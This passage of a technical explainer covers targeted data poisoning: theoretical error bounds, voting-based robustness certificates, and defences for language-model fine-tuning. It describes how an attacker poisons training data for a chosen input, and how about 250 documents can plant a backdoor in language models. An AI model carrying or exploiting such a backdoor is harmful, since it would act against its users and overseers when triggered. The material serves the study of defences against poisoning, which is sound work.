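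Suppose that every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ labels a sign a speed limit when its resemblance score $s$ is above some threshold. A threshold of 0 matches every label in a possibly poisoned training set of 1,000 signs, and 40 of the signs labelled "speed limit" have scores between 0 and 0.3. A new sign scores 0.3. Any classifier in the family that labels it a stop sign must have a threshold of at least 0.3, so it misclassifies those 40 training signs. If the attacker corrupted at most 39 examples, none of these classifiers can be the true rule, so the new sign is a speed limit.

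The assumption that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the true rule is difficult to satisfy. If the true rule depends on something other than a threshold on $s$, the guarantee does not hold. A very flexible family is more likely to contain the true rule, but it usually also contains classifiers that fit the training data and disagree about the new input, so the learner can guarantee very little. When no classifier in the family is perfect, the guarantee weakens, and the attacker can cause a mistake, but only on an input that every low-error classifier in the family gets wrong.

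### The theory of an attacker who knows the input

Learning theorists have studied corrupted training data since Valiant's work in 1985, which Kearns and Li developed further in 1993. In their model, the attacker wants to raise the overall error. Write $f_{S'}$ for the classifier that a learner produces from the training set $S'$, and $B_\eta(S)$ for all the training sets that an attacker can reach by altering a share $\eta$ of $S$. In simplified form, the older model measures

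$$\max_{S'\in B_\eta(S)}\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f_{S'}(x)\neq y\big]$$

An attacker who knows the test input can prepare a different poisoned set for each one. The relevant error is then

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{some }S'\in B_\eta(S)\text{ gives }f_{S'}(x)\neq y\big]$$

which is the share of inputs that someone could attack successfully. It can be large even if each separate attack affects almost nothing but its target.

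Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, showed that this error can be brought close to zero if the attacker's share of the data shrinks toward zero as the training set grows. They assume that the true rule belongs to $\mathcal{H}$ and that $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable from clean data. Their proof uses voting. If an attacker can alter $\sqrt n$ of $n$ examples, such as 10,000 of 100 million, the developers could split the data into $n^{3/4}$ parts, which here means one million parts of 100 examples each. As $n$ grows, the parts grow too, so nearly every classifier eventually gives the right answer. The certificate then approaches half the number of parts, which grows faster than the number of examples the attacker can alter. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, Gao and colleagues prove that the error can approach 100%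 in some problems with linear classifiers.

The harm from poisoning a fixed share of the training data depends on the VC dimension $d$ of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that when $\mathcal{H}$ contains the true rule, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to $\eta d$. A learner that makes no random choices can achieve this error and issue certificates of about $\eta n$ changes for most inputs.

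To see where the product $\eta d$ comes from, suppose inputs fall into 101 groups and the learner has to learn each group's label separately, so $d=101$. One group contains 80% of the inputs, and the other 100 contain 0.2% each. An attacker with $\eta=0.1\%$ sees that the test input is in one of the small groups and reverses half of that group's training labels. The group's labels are then evenly split, so the learner can only guess. The small groups together contain 20% of the inputs, and the learner guesses wrong on half of those, so the error is 10%, or about $\eta d$. An attacker who had to choose one poisoned set for all inputs could do this to only one small group, which would add 0.1 percentage points to the error.

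### Imperfect labels and random choices

Often no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ is always right, perhaps because the labels are partly random. Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the lowest error that any of them achieves. Hanneke and colleagues found a deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) whose error is at most a constant times $\mathrm{OPT}$ plus a term proportional to $\eta d$. They also proved that every deterministic learner has an error of at least $2\,\mathrm{OPT}$ on some problems. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that an attacker can push every deterministic learner's error close to 100% with very little poisoning. The upper bound rules this out when $\mathrm{OPT}$ is close to zero. In the worst cases, $\mathrm{OPT}$ is near one half, so the labels are almost entirely random.

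For example, suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to predict one more, and an attacker knows the result of that toss and may alter 1% of the others. Without an attack, any prediction is wrong half the time. If the learner predicts whichever side came up more often, the attacker can nearly always make the wrong side the more common one by altering up to 100 tosses, because the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50 and is usually within 100 of 5,000. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time.

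Now suppose the learner picks a threshold at random between 40% and 60% and predicts heads if the share of heads is above it. Altering 1% of the tosses changes the prediction only if the threshold is within one percentage point of the actual share, which happens about 10% of the time. The learner is wrong in those cases and in half of the others, or about 55% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attacker sees the threshold, which doesn't help much because the coin's bias was fixed before the learner chose the threshold.

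The random threshold can increase the error even without an attack. If the coin comes up heads 55% of the time, always predicting heads gives an error of 45%, but the random threshold gives 47.5%. A wider range of thresholds adds more error on biased coins, while a narrower one gives the attacker more influence. For a range of width $w$, the added error is of the order of $w$ and the attacker's influence is of the order of $\eta/w$, so they balance when $w$ is about $\sqrt\eta$.

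Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the same trade-off applies to the general problem. A randomized learner's best guaranteed error exceeds $\mathrm{OPT}$ by about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Their learner picks a classifier at random, strongly favouring those with low training error, but keeps the probabilities smooth so that changing a few examples can't change them much. The guarantee can be extended to attackers who see the learner's random choices. More data doesn't remove the extra error if the attacker's share stays the same. Imperfect labels can make poisoning much more damaging. For example, with $d=100$ and $\eta=0.01\%$, $\eta d$ is 1%, but $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 10%.

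### Large neural networks

These bounds guarantee almost nothing for a large neural network, because its VC dimension is too high. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained could memorise random labels for 50,000 pictures, which suggests a VC dimension of at least that order. Altering one of those pictures then gives $\eta d=1$, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 100%. This doesn't prove that altering one picture is enough for an attack, because the matching lower bounds concern the hardest possible distributions of data, and photographs may be much easier.

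Gao and colleagues also found in experiments that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks (the usual type for pictures), tended to be more vulnerable to attacks on a known input. Regularisation didn't help against these attacks, although it can limit attacks on overall accuracy.

The certificate from voting depends only on the votes the networks cast, not on the VC dimension, but it is limited by the amount of data each network needs. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that this limits every defence, so that if the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an input right, no method can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. They prove this for several simple problems, such as classes with bell-shaped distributions. If the conjecture is true in general, voting is within a constant factor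 of the best possible defence, and developers can strengthen it by finding networks that learn from less data. Better data augmentation alone roughly doubled the size of the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, at similar accuracy.

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in language models trained on datasets of very different sizes, so the attacker's share shrinks as the data grow. Under Gao and colleagues' theorem, a defence is possible in that case, but the models that vote would be impractically small. A certificate against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. Dividing Souly and colleagues' largest dataset, 260 billion tokens, among 500 models leaves 520 million tokens each. At their usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, whereas the model they trained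 on the full dataset had 13 billion.

Fine-tuning is more manageable because every model can start from the same pretrained one. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divide the fine-tuning data among several models, which vote on each token. A changed token affects all the later ones, so the guarantee has to cover the whole sequence. Many changes of wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many changes to the data an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful token, which is often more than the number needed to change the token at all. In the earlier vote of 180 to 60, the runner-up could win after 60 or 61 changes, but a label that started with no votes would need 90 or 91.

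Ghitu and Wicker certified that an agent would not make particular harmful tool calls even if an attacker had modified up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%, but many models have to run to generate each token. The shared pretrained model also has to be clean, since a backdoor already in it could influence all the votes.
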